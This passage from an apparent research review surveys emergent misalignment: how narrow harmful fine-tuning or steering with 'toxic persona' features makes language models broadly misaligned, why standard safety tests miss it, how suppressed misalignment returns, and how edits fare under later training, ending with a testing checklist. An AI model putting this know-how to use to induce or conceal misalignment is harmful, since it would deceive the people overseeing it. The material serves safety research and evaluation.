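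Other details of the original finding are less well supported. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code data and got misaligned replies 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational one, whereas the original rate was higher with the insecure version. The scoring is also crude, because Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a cutoff at 30 mostly measures how often it gave one particular score.

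The misalignment is uneven, too. In another experiment, Nadaf tested a model trained on bad advice with 83 groups of questions. It gave misaligned answers in 58 groups, with rates as high as nearly half. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. A model's activations on a question before the harmful training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterward. A developer who tests a handful of prompts could easily pick ones that the change barely affects.

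A standard safety test can miss emergent misalignment, which mainly makes a model give harmful answers to harmless questions and has much less effect on how it handles harmful ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no strong sign of it on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

### A direction that was already there

Models that learn different bad habits seem to change in much the same way. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Nadaf measured this for three published models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

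Wang and colleagues investigated what such a direction represents by using a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into features. They found ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

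Vetter and colleagues did the same in open models, using features whose activity changed during the harmful training and whose descriptions seemed relevant. The table shows the share of misaligned replies after training and under steering with the best single feature.

| Model | After harmful training | Features that worked, out of those tried | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 9 of 29 | 62% |
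| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 7 of 39 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23–27% | 4 of 33 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–27% | 5 of 25 | 16% |

Four out of five of the chosen features did not induce misalignment. But 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool in three of the models, were far less effective, with best misalignment rates averaging 0.2% or less. The successful features led to different kinds of bad conduct. One Gemma 2 feature produced fantasies of world domination and another produced rigid rules about gender, so "the" misalignment direction is probably a family of related directions.

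Nadaf's experiment is the best evidence that the structure exists before the harmful training. The model read identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and Nadaf used the differences in activations to define a small subspace, without using a misaligned model. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout harmful training cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's subspace to the untouched model produced misaligned replies up to 45.4% of the time.

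However, the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The results also come from a single model.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, propose that such directions are "gateway features", which give access to behavior already encoded in the weights. They argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model which dictators to invite to dinner, so the model must already have been able to give those answers. Training only has to make them accessible, and a small adapter can do that by acting as a permanent steering vector.

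A rival explanation, that narrow training makes the model forget its safety training, can't fully account for the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that steering works in the middle layers and hardly at all in late ones, as we would expect if the direction acts as an early switch. That evidence is weaker, because the layers where a vector works can depend on how researchers made the vector, as Popp and colleagues found for writing style.

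If the gateway account is right, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which has the same mathematical form as the change Xu and Sheng make to each matrix in their style edits. An edit toward warmth could also bring in other behavior that the model associates with warm characters, such as flattery.

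None of these experiments tests such an edit, though. The models were trained on thousands of harmful examples, and training on good advice about the same topics left them almost unchanged. The results for random features suggest that an arbitrary disturbance seldom produces coherent misalignment either. The closest evidence for tone is a finding cited by Vetter and colleagues that training on purely aesthetic preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. The closest evidence for a small deliberate edit is that inserting the biased sentence about gender with ROME also raised bias about race and religion.

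### Some behaviors steer better than others

The side effects of an edit also depend on what it is meant to change. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors of five kinds and compared the results with those from a prompt that told the model what to be. A judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

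| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned conduct, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth kind, formatting, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing reliably but often did worse than the prompt at writing in capitals.

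Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A steering vector for Marie Curie may make the model sound like a scientist without making it recall her life. A prompt that names Curie, however, gives the model a name it can use to retrieve facts about her. Xu and Sheng similarly failed to create a convincing botanist with a style edit.

The ranking of the other kinds is uncertain. Bas and Novak report that in a separate experiment on steering strength, character types and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned conduct peaked lower and faded sooner. This nearly reverses the order in the table. Public figures came last both times, so the conclusion about knowledge is better supported than any claim that personality is especially easy to steer.

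Steering had much worse side effects than prompting. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted replies. Steered models often ignored the user's question and performed the trait instead. These averages may include strengths that no developer would choose, because the strength experiments went well past the point where the trait was strongest. Still, quality fell steadily as strength rose, so a developer can't assume that some range of strengths is free of side effects.

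Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how much the examples with and without a behavior differed and how well steering worked, although they had expected larger differences to help. A developer therefore has to run the edited model to learn how well a steering vector works.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Instead of steering, a developer can use weight arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the difference between two versions of a model's weights. The C-ΔΘ edits to refusal work this way. Xu and colleagues treat weight edits and steering as versions of one operation, a change to the weights that a control signal switches on. That doesn't necessarily mean the two generalize equally well.

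Nadaf's results suggest this depends on finding the right weights. Nadaf subtracted from the three misaligned models the part of their weight changes that lay along the persona subspace. This didn't reduce broad misalignment, probably because that part made up only 0.3% of the total change. Removing the subspace from a misaligned model's activations while it wrote its replies did reduce misalignment, by about 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%).

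A third experiment tested whether the edit removed a disposition or only hid it. Nadaf projected the subspace out of the weights that write to the residual stream, then steered the edited model back toward misalignment. If the edit had removed the disposition, this should have required stronger steering than before the edit. It required the same strength, and about 97% of the persona structure had re-formed inside the removed subspace.

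The effects of weight changes don't simply add up, either. Nadaf trained four adapters on bad data from four areas and added them together. The sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters each did alone. A model trained on all four areas at once, with the same total amount of data, raised it more than the sum did. This measure isn't very specific, since a mixture of harmless data raised it nearly as much, but the result is a reason not to assume that two weight edits tested separately will work together.

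Nadaf's failed removals don't show that steering always beats weight edits, because they all used the same simple way of translating an activation direction into weights. The overlap between that translation and the weights that training had changed was about what chance would predict. The weight edits to style and reasoning show that a better choice of weights can change behavior. A fair comparison would tune a weight edit and a steering vector equally carefully for the same behavior and test both on new kinds of prompt.

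### Does later training erase edits?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects fact edits in 254 configurations. They edited older models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on unrelated data such as commonsense questions, and checked the edits again. The table shows the success rate for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on a question-answering dataset.

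| Model | After editing | After LoRA fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

MEMIT's edits usually survived fine-tuning better than AlphaEdit's. After 100 edits to Llama-2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's score by about 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by about 35. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because it writes them into little-used directions, which makes them specific but also lets later training overwrite them without any penalty.

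In some tests on CounterFact, fine-tuning broke some edits but made others work that had previously failed, so the overall success rate barely changed. Cheng and colleagues therefore also count the share of successful edits that later fail.

They also report that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them. This comparison looks faulty. Their all-layer success rates for Llama-2, 98% after 100 edits and 90.55% after 1,000, are identical to figures they give elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Their other all-layer results for Llama-2 on the same task are between 48% and 66%, no better than the results for training some layers. One result doesn't depend on that comparison. Training only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed cut its success rate from 96% to 72%. An edit evidently depends on the rest of the network staying the same, so freezing the edited layers won't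 protect it.

The evidence about behavior is less direct, because it mostly concerns habits learned through fine-tuning rather than small edits. Those habits can disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which almost eliminated its broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%. But the model fine-tuned on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code. Training on another topic seems to suppress the broad misalignment more than it reverses the tendency to write insecure code.

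Rao and colleagues realigned their model with about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but training it on the risky advice again could undo this once the safe and risky answers were matched in length. At first, the model had stayed aligned through the retraining, but only because the safe answers were much longer. A superficial difference like this could just as easily make an edit to tone look durable.

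A suppressed behavior can also return in some contexts. When Nadaf gave the model with the projected weights a prompt that invited bad conduct, its preference for misaligned answers rose past the threshold for counting the disposition as restored. Nadaf tested only one prompt at one strength, but the result means a low rate of bad replies to ordinary prompts isn't enough to show that an edit removed a behavior.

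The most encouraging result for long conversations comes from the personalization test, in which edits lasted ten turns. But ten turns isn't long, and a preference such as liking ice cream is much closer to a fact than warmth is.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, might distort a small edit without erasing it. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and an edit raises each weight by 0.001. If the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the edit will make about one in ten round to the next value up, and the rest will round to the same value as before. The average change is still 0.001, but it is concentrated in about a tenth of the weights, which each rise by 0.01. Whether a real edit would survive this depends on how much it relies on the exact combination of weight changes.

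### Checks for anyone making such an edit

These studies justify a fairly demanding set of tests:

1. Before editing, write down which properties should change, which may change and which must not. Otherwise it's too easy to call any side effect generalization afterward.
2. Compare the edit with a plain instruction and with random edits of the same size. To claim that the behavior is located where the edit was made, also compare it with equally well-tuned edits elsewhere.
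3. Ask hundreds of harmless, open-ended questions on unrelated topics, sample several replies to each, and look at the results question by question. An average can hide a few questions on which the model behaves very badly.
4. Score coherence and relevance separately from the target behavior, and have people read some of the replies.
5. Measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, along with factual accuracy, math and code.
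6. Look inside the model as well, if possible. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioral test still found no misalignment.
7. If the aim is to remove a behavior, try to bring it back with prompts and with steering, and compare how much effort this takes before and after the edit.
8. Repeat the tests on the version that users will get, after any further fine-tuning, merging or quantization, and in conversations as long as theirs. Track individual prompts, because new successes can mask new failures.
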